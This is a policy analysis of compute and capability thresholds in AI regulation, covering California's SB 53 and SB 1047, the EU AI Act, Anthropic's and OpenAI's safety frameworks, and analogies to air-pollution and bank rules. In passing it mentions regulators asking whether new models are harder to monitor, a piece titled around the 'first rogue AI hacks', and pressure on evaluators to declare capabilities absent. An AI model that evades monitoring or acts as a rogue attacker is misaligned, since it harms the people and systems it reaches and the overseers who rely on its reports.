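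Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security in response. It has also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, and being able to press companies for answers is the clearest advantage the EU has gained from having a law, because a government that relies on goodwill has to accept the first answer. In late November, though, the Commission was still collecting information and had not used any of it to write a better rule.

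Britain has the reverse problem. Its AI Security Institute has turned two years of tests into a public report on trends in AI capabilities, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents as a shared evidence base. But the government has no comparable incident data. In October 2026 it was still considering how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

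Europe's compliance data may also be limited in what it can show. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers partly set the criteria by which the office judges them. A developer decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it doesn't have to disclose that it made these decisions. Two developers could each report that their model passed its cyber tests, even if one tried ten times as hard to make its model fail.

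In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups call for the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with its own evaluations, and with fines or removal from the market where necessary.

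Even perfectly honest reports could reveal only false alarms, not misses, if they came only from developers of models above the threshold. In the earlier example with 40 new models, 12 were above the threshold and 6 of those were dangerous. A regulator with full information on all 12 would know that half of them were false alarms, but it couldn't calculate the threshold's sensitivity. The threshold catches 75% of the dangerous models if 2 of the 28 models below it are dangerous, but 23% if 20 of them are.

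Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only the patients who test positive on an initial test are given a more thorough one. The remedy is to give some of the others the thorough test too. Suppose the regulator picked 7 of the 28 models below the threshold at random and found that 2 were dangerous. Its best estimate would be that 8 of the 28 were dangerous, and that the threshold had caught 6 of 14 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 43%. A sample of 7 is too small for much confidence, but it is much better than no sample.

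Data only on models above a threshold will not help much in deciding where the threshold should be. The EU could, at least in principle, also collect data on models below its threshold, because the AI Office can ask for documents on any general-purpose model. California can't, because SB 53 doesn't cover models below its threshold.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Companies set capability thresholds before any government required them to. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, a month before Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks specifying which risks they considered intolerable. Several missed the February 2025 deadline, and breaking the promise carried little risk beyond embarrassment.

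Governments then began to turn the promise into a duty. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a safety framework, and SB 53 requires one from every large developer. Transformer counted 27 signatories to the Code by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. Signing is voluntary, but Christoph explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

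The compute thresholds determine which companies the law holds to the norm, though they didn't create it. This matters most for developers that never adopted a framework or want to drop one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that required transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

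SB 53 constrains companies' thresholds fairly loosely, because a company can relax its own capability threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law can make it normal to have a threshold, but it has much less effect on where companies set it.

### Two thresholds that changed what a company did

In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a threshold for weapons of mass destruction that nobody had validated. A model would reach the threshold if it could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Any model that reached it needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological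 weapon did about 2.5 times as well with the model as people who had only the internet.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It added classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers and block those that would help with such weapons. It also put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights from theft. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at the level below.

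The threshold was probably a major reason Anthropic applied the safeguards. No law required them, and Anthropic wasn't responding to a disaster. The evidence was also ambiguous, and a company without a written rule could easily have taken that as permission to release the model with its usual safeguards.

Anthropic would probably have added some kind of filter even without the threshold. It had been developing classifiers for months, though partly because its policy would eventually require them, and OpenAI adopted similar safeguards that summer under its own framework. The threshold more plausibly affected the filter's timing and the security of the model's weights, a protection that customers don't see and have little reason to ask for.

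Anthropic could also change the rule itself. About a week before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. A company policy is easier to narrow than a statute. Even so, the company ended up with much stronger protections than it had before.

The cause of OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is harder to identify. OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it could introduce stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI said its tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost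 and delays to frontier research".

The hack of Hugging Face had happened less than a month earlier, so OpenAI had a strong reason to tighten its security regardless of its framework. The hack made stopping work urgent, but the framework's threshold probably helped determine which work OpenAI stopped. Since April 2025, the framework had called for safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model at the critical level. Without that rule, OpenAI might have improved its test environments and carried on working on Astra.

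The pause can't have delayed the model for long. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra by early September, before its public release.

The law probably had little to do with either decision. Anthropic acted before SB 53 existed. By the time of OpenAI's pause, SB 53 required the company to follow its published framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Both cases are good evidence that an unvalidated threshold can change a company's conduct. Because both involved capability thresholds, they are only weak evidence for compute thresholds, for which there is no comparably clear case.

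A company that has paid for safeguards may start to want different things from the law. In the same month as the pause, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

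Safety frameworks became law in much the same way. A few companies adopted them voluntarily, and legislators later required others to do the same. If California accepts OpenAI's proposal and keeps its current threshold, a competitor that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations will not have to do any of this monitoring.

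## Whether early thresholds fix bad proxies in place

In the worked example, lock-in had an expected cost of $200 million, enough by itself to determine whether acting early paid off. A poor threshold could persist because later laws copy the number, developers adjust to the measure instead of the danger, or people come to treat the proxy as the risk itself.

### How 10^26 spread

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 figure was to apply only "until such technical conditions are defined". The order also used it provisionally for foreign customers who train models on American cloud computers.

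Nobody replaced the stopgap compute threshold of 10^26, which remained in use after the 2023 order ended and is now in three state statutes. The Commerce Department kept the figure in a reporting rule that it never finished. California's legislators used it in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, and New York followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois has the same threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the compute thresholds in American bills to the 2023 order.

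Some people who repeat the 10^26 figure misdescribe what it measures. CSIS and the legislature's own analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), both define FLOPs as operations per second, which is a speed, but the threshold is a total number of operations. The error does no legal harm, but it suggests that legislators weren't debating whether 10^26 was the right amount.

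Copying lets a developer do one calculation for all three states, but it can also make a mistake slower to correct. Suppose each legislature has a 50% chance of updating its threshold in any given year. After two years, any one state has a 75% chance of having updated, but the chance that all three have is only 42%. This assumes that the states act independently, and they probably don't. If California changed its number, New York and Illinois might well copy the new one.

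The federal government has since shown that a later rule can use a different measure. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews, Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of what a model can do in a cyberattack rather than compute. The order didn't define the threshold but set an August 1 deadline for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

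### Adjusting to the measure

A developer has a reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it is more burdensome than staying below. SB 53 creates only a weak incentive, since a start-up seems unlikely to train a worse model to avoid a little paperwork. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, but it attributes this to better algorithms, and there is no evidence that the law contributed.

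There is better evidence of adjustment when the consequences are heavier. Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow development if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the next capability thresholds. Writing from inside the company, Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for a policy change he had led, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But his account is unflattering to Anthropic and fits the incentives the old policy created.

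Export controls on computer chips are a second example. The United States restricts exports to China of chips above certain performance levels. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules, and made up some of the difference with efficient training methods. The companies therefore got much of the capability that the controls were meant to keep from them.

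This lock-in gets worse as the duties attached to a threshold get heavier. A threshold that works tolerably for a reporting law could become much less accurate if a legislature later used it to trigger a ban or require an expensive safeguard.

### When the proxy becomes the definition

Gupta and Reddie argue that American officials have already confused compute with danger. They say compute "steadily became the objective" because the government never defined what it would mean to weaponise AI. Their main example is a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and trained models, largely by amount of compute. Within four months, the department said it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. It said little about the weapons the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025, the administration approved sales of powerful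 Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

Some military uses of AI need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces run models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap computers. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training models to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

This is good evidence that a compute threshold can divert a debate from weapons to chips, but poor evidence of lock-in, because the rule barely lasted four months. The small military models also aren't a fair test of the AI Act's threshold or California's, which cover general-purpose models. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 widely agreed that compute alone can't show whether a risk is acceptable, so specialists, at least, haven't made this mistake.

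The text of SB 53 is better evidence. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one to which a "frontier model" contributes, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore can't pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however capable it is. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to California's and New York's.

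The duty to report incidents has the same limit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act requires developers to report critical incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report those involving other models. If companies report only what they must, a legislator who reads California's yearly summaries could easily conclude that the threshold catches all the dangerous models.

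### Powers to change a threshold

Supporters of early thresholds reply that a legislature can include a way to update them, as the EU did in the AI Act. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which are rules it writes itself that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

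The Commission hasn't used this power to change the figure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August.

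Changing the threshold is difficult partly because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Erben and colleagues explain that more efficient algorithms favour a lower threshold, while society's adaptation to AI and the regulator's limited staff favour a higher one. They recommended 10^26 in 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that it had trained some frontier models with less. If the Commission had promptly adopted that figure, it might now be trying to reverse the change.

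Erben and colleagues also compare ways to keep a threshold up to date, all of which developers could exploit. Companies can influence a threshold that is always a tenth of the largest known training run through what they disclose, and they can time their training around reviews held on fixed dates. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, along with formal reviews twice a year. Continuous assessment reacts faster but makes it harder for developers to plan. Even a threshold that lasts six months has to allow for training compute to double in that time.

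California has a much weaker mechanism. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update by regulation which models the law covered. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". A yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology to the legislature replaced the Attorney General's power.

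There were reasonable arguments for the amendment. It is a little uncomfortable to let the attorney general, who enforces the law, decide whom it covers, and companies could plan more easily if only the legislature could change the definition. But the same round of amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, so SB 53 lost both the quick way to correct the threshold and a second way to cover a model that the threshold missed.

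Lock-in and political backlash seem to be connected, although the worked example treated them as separate harms. SB 53's drafters reduced opposition partly by making the threshold harder to change, which increased the risk of lock-in.

### What California's reviewers must consider

The yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for a legal definition, and training compute meets them better than capability tests do.

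| What reviewers must consider | Training compute | Capability test | Company's revenue or research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know early? | Yes, from its training plan | Only once there is a model to test | Yes, from its accounts |
| Is it simple to work out? | Mostly, though the rules for distillation and reused models are unsettled | No; the result depends on the software, token limit and number of attempts | Yes |
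| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, with records from cloud companies | Only with access to the model | Yes, with access to the accounts |

The list has no criterion for how well a definition identifies dangerous models. A reviewer who learned that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had reached the frontier would have good reason to recommend a change, but the easiest change to defend under these criteria would be a different amount of compute. The criteria mainly count against measures that assess danger most directly. They still allow some alternatives to compute, since a threshold on research spending would meet them at least as well.

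The new federal test has the problems the criteria are meant to prevent. It is classified, so developers may not know in advance whether it will cover their models, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out, and outsiders can't check the result. It may still be a better guide to which models could carry out a serious cyberattack.

California's reviewers must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition by law or regulation, the reviewers must align with it as far as the act's purposes allow. These requirements could help California abandon a bad number or lead it to adopt another bad one. No such federal definition exists yet, so the nearest models are the EU's threshold and the revoked order from which California took the 10^26 figure.

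### From total dust to fine particles

Older regulations give a longer record of what happens to crude measures. In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first national limits on particles in the air, based on their total weight. Inspectors drew air through a filter and weighed what it caught, which was cheap and repeatable but mostly measured coarse dust. Weight rises with the cube of diameter, so one grain 25 micrometres across weighs as much as a thousand grains of 2.5 micrometres. The nose and throat stop most large grains, while small ones can reach deep into the lungs. A city could reduce its total by controlling dust from roads and building sites without doing much about smoke and exhaust.

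In 1987 the EPA replaced total dust with PM10 as its measure. PM10 counts only particles up to about 10 micrometres, which can get past the throat. In 1997 the EPA added a limit on PM2.5, the fine particles, after large studies had linked them to early deaths. In the best known of these studies, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and that death rates were more closely correlated with fine particles than with total dust.

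The first measure gave the country a network of monitors and a long series of readings, which researchers used to show that more people died on days with dirtier air. But the official readings couldn't show which particles caused the harm. For that, the six-cities researchers ran their own monitors, and from 1979 the EPA operated a separate network that sorted particles by size. Similarly, records of training compute alone won't show which abilities make a model dangerous.

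The first measure also lasted too long. EPA scientists proposed a size-based standard in 1979, eight years before the agency adopted one. Some of that time went to research and consultation that any careful agency would have needed, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the old standard caused.

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. The agency often ran late, but outsiders could sue. The American Lung Association did, and a court set the schedule for the review that led to the PM2.5 limit. Neither California nor the EU has anything quite like this for AI. California's legislature can ignore the yearly recommendation, and the Commission has to amend its threshold only "when necessary", with no fixed date for deciding whether it is. A five-year cycle would also be far too long for AI, because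 training compute growing four- to five-fold a year would rise more than a thousandfold between reviews.

### The size of a bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to undergo stress tests, hold more assets that were easy to sell, and plan for their own collapse. Total assets are a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do. They have the same advantages as compute, because a bank knows its size in advance and outsiders can check it.

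The $50 billion threshold soon drew complaints that it caught ordinary regional lenders. Barney Frank, one of the two lawmakers the act is named after, came to think it was too low. Some banks also adjusted to the measure. New York Community Bank, for example, sold loans to keep its assets under $50 billion, which didn't necessarily make it safer. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but left the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks above $100 billion.

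When Congress revised Dodd-Frank, it changed the threshold but still measured banks by size, even though a better measure already existed. Since 2015, the Federal Reserve had scored the very largest banks on their links to other institutions, their complexity and their activity abroad, as well as their size. International regulators had developed the basic method separately, so Dodd-Frank's threshold contributed little to it, and there is no clear sign that the threshold held it back. In 2019, however, the Federal Reserve added some other risk indicators when it decided which rules should apply to banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

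Raising the threshold also had a downside. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, well above the original threshold. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and supervisors, but also found that the looser rules had made supervision less effective. The EU would run a similar risk by raising its threshold to 10^26.

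The worked example assumed a one-in-three chance that the crude threshold would last two years too long, at $300 million a year, for an expected cost of $200 million. If the possible delay were eight years, the gap between the EPA scientists' proposal and the new standard, the expected cost would be $800 million. Even the optimistic version, in which developers' reports bring the validated measure forward by a year, would then lose $400 million instead of gaining $200 million. If an enforceable review limited the delay to one year, the expected cost would fall to $100 million, and acting early would break even without any learning.

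### Dropping a threshold before it binds

A developer can also drop a threshold too soon. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions said the company would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the new version, Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do, but many of the tougher measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by governments, become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised public but non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

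The timing supports the critics. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards by then without a pause, perhaps of years, or a comparable slowdown, so the commitment was likely to become burdensome soon. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

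Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second is a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety rules. The third is that one company can't meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

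Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky puts more weight on the old policy's bad design. Its requirements were based on what would make the risk low, without regard to what the company could achieve, and he thinks ambitious but achievable goals get more done.

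Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They prefer an open change to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency, and they point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

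Better measurement would have solved only part of the problem. With a validated test, Anthropic could have determined whether a model had crossed the threshold and made a stronger case to governments and competitors. But the test would not have reduced what the company stood to lose by pausing, or stopped competitors from overtaking it in the meantime.

A law can do more about competition, because it binds every company it covers and no single company can repeal it. Making a threshold slow to change risks keeping a bad one, but it also makes a good one harder to abandon when it becomes expensive. SB 53 gives capability thresholds little of this protection, since companies choose their own. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment, and it did nothing to prevent this.

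## Whether early thresholds waste political capital and provoke backlash

A legislature that passes a crude threshold could find it harder to pass a good one later. Critics who make this argument assume that support for AI regulation is limited, that a fight over a weak measure uses up some of that support, and that opponents will then cite the measure's flaws against better rules. In the worked example, this cost was $200 million.

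California's experience is close to a test of whether early thresholds waste political capital. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the governor vetoed it, and the legislature tried again the next year.

### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047. An early version covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any model likely to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, describes an amendment that removed the capability test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices.

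Supporters could now promise small companies that the bill wouldn't apply to them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that only a new law could change the $100 million figure and called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

The new cost condition, however, made the threshold worse at finding dangerous models. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If computing prices halved, the developer would have needed 2.9 × 10^26. The threshold would have risen every time prices fell, while better algorithms were letting developers build equally capable models with less compute. A state board could adjust the compute figure, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains, but lowering it would not have covered models that cost less than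 $100 million.

The amendment didn't win over the industry. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. Meta and Google raised the same concern in letters to Wiener, according to Tech Brew (2024). Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote that the bill would make developers "liable for scenarios they are not best positioned to prevent". Other business opponents warned that Chinese companies were catching up and that this was the worst time for California to impose new burdens.

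Most of these complaints have little to do with compute. A company that fears liability for its customers' crimes will fear it whether the law selects models by compute, by capability or by a perfect measure of danger.

Governor Newsom attacked the threshold when he vetoed the bill, which had passed both chambers. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". This is the best evidence for the view that crude measures discredit regulation, because the governor used a real flaw in the threshold to justify his veto.

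But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and much lighter duties. He probably would not have signed it if the number had been his main objection. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* shows the same preference for lighter duties among free-market critics. It calls SB 1047 "heavy-handed" and SB 53 a better first step, even though it predicts that the 10^26 threshold will become outdated.

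### What the defeat cost

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its final report in June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, into a transparency bill for the largest developers (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). New York and Illinois then enacted laws with the same thresholds. On this reading, SB 1047 used a lot of political capital but served as a first draft for three statutes.

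The other reading focuses on what SB 53 left out of SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. California still has no such requirement, and the one in Illinois starts in 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened it further. In July 2025, for example, the committee added a revenue condition of $100 million to protect smaller start-ups, and this had risen to $500 million by the time Newsom signed the bill.

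Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener himself calls the choice of a narrower law a mistake and argues that SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face.

Choosing between these readings means guessing what would have happened if Wiener had never proposed SB 1047. If a disclosure law could have passed in 2024, the fight delayed it by about a year. If nothing could have passed until the governor's own experts recommended it, the fight did very little harm and may have helped, since Newsom convened those experts because of the veto. In either case, the loss of the audits wasn't a harm caused by proposing the bill, because they wouldn't have happened without it.

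The worked example's $200 million political cost could come from a 10% chance of a five-year delay. A one-year delay would have to be 50% likely to have the same expected cost. A failed bill could also lead to the next law passing sooner, in which case the political cost would be negative.

The fear of backlash is in some tension with the fear of lock-in, because legislatures are unlikely to keep copying a threshold that everyone regards as discredited. Three legislatures adopted the 10^26 figure even after a bitter public fight, a veto that singled it out, and substantial academic criticism. The threshold's flaws seem to have damaged its reputation too little.

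Wasted effort is a separate concern because few people work on these laws. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a group that small can lose most of a year by backing the wrong bill.

### Achiam and Shavit on FLOP thresholds

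Two people who had worked at OpenAI argued publicly about FLOP thresholds in June 2026. Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher there, said the thresholds had always been bad policy and had drawn effort away from usable technical standards. Yo Shavit, who worked on AI policy, defended them, saying they had protected small models. Others replied to Achiam that opponents of regulation had blocked better rules.

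Achiam's version of the political argument is more serious because it doesn't depend on backlash. If advocates spend three years on a numerical threshold and nobody writes the tests, the validated measure is delayed. In the worked example, a one-year delay increased the loss from $100 million to $400 million.

It's hard to find evidence that thresholds caused the shortage of standards, though. The EU's rules for high-risk systems don't use a compute threshold, yet their standards were so late that the EU had to postpone the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote some of the best tests while American states were debating compute thresholds. Companies that dislike compute thresholds have not supplied the missing standards either. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint gives far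 more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how models would be measured, where the thresholds would be, or who would do the assessing. Good standards are difficult to write, and few people with political influence have made them a priority.

Shavit was right about small models. A start-up that trains a model with 10^24 operations knows without running any tests that SB 53 doesn't apply to it. This supports using a compute threshold as a filter, but it doesn't show that the filter left enough time and attention for the tests that were supposed to follow.

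The record partly supports those who blamed the opponents. The 2024 amendment to SB 1047 removed the test of equivalent capability, and concessions to opponents of SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust whom the law covered. Still, nobody had a measure that developers could have used to apply SB 1047's capability test, so Achiam could fairly answer that the better standard these provisions left room for didn't exist.

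### A federal threshold at 10^25

The same dispute then moved to Washington, with a lower compute threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law for developers that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The company added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold might then make sense.

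On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it the next day in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on November 30 that smaller developers would struggle to absorb the costs, which would favour rich laboratories.

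The cost argument is sound but limited. If compliance costs $5 million a year, an invented figure, it takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million and 0.1% at one that earns $5 billion. And 10^25 FLOP is no longer very hard to reach, given how little the computing costs and how many models Kumar and Manning expect to cross that level.

But the company with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing under Anthropic's framework unless it also spent more than $1 billion a year on research, which few start-ups do. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill translates the framework into legislative language, so it presumably includes the spending condition too. If Congress dropped that condition and kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold, Sacks would have a strong case.

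His word "eventually" may support a better argument. As more software companies sell AI products, more of them will earn $500 million from AI without being near the frontier. Anthropic's definition of a covered developer also leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes another company's large model has "developed" a model above the threshold. If it has, the law could reach many established software firms. They could afford to comply, but most of them would not be the developers the law is meant to cover.

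EconoTimes puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. But Anthropic trained some Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the threshold, so the threshold is closer to the current frontier than its critics assumed.

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks's firm invests in start-ups, while Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than a new competitor can and would gain from one federal standard replacing several state ones. A year earlier, Sacks had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). That accusation fits this proposal poorly, because the proposal exempts small companies and covers Anthropic itself. The charge would fit better if the exemptions were narrow or temporary.

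Safety advocates were furious about the same draft for the opposite reason. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Cimino's reply to the main complaints, which concerned the override of state laws, the burden of proof for blocking a model, and risk thresholds copied from California law. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" those thresholds. Replacing the compute threshold with a perfect measure would not have resolved any of these complaints.

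Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks Congress is unusually willing to act on AI at the moment and worries that passing this weak bill could end that willingness and keep stronger rules out. This is nearly the reverse of the argument about SB 1047, because here passing the bill would use up the political support. The concern is also more plausible at the federal level, where weak rules can be slow to change. Congress took eight years to raise Dodd-Frank's threshold for banks.

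### Attempts to override state law

The federal campaign against state AI laws is the obvious place to look for any backlash against early thresholds. These are its main proposals.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would have overridden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Moratorium in President Trump's budget bill | AI regulation in general | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| March 2026 | White House policy framework | AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | A request for Congress to legislate |
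| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, temporarily | The two later introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft | Some state rules on frontier AI safety | Anthropic said it would revise the draft |

The timing suggests that thresholds did not cause the push for a moratorium. When the Senate voted in July 2025, no state had a compute threshold in force, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Supporters of the moratorium may have had SB 1047 in mind, but they were plainly objecting to much more than compute thresholds, since the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI of any kind.

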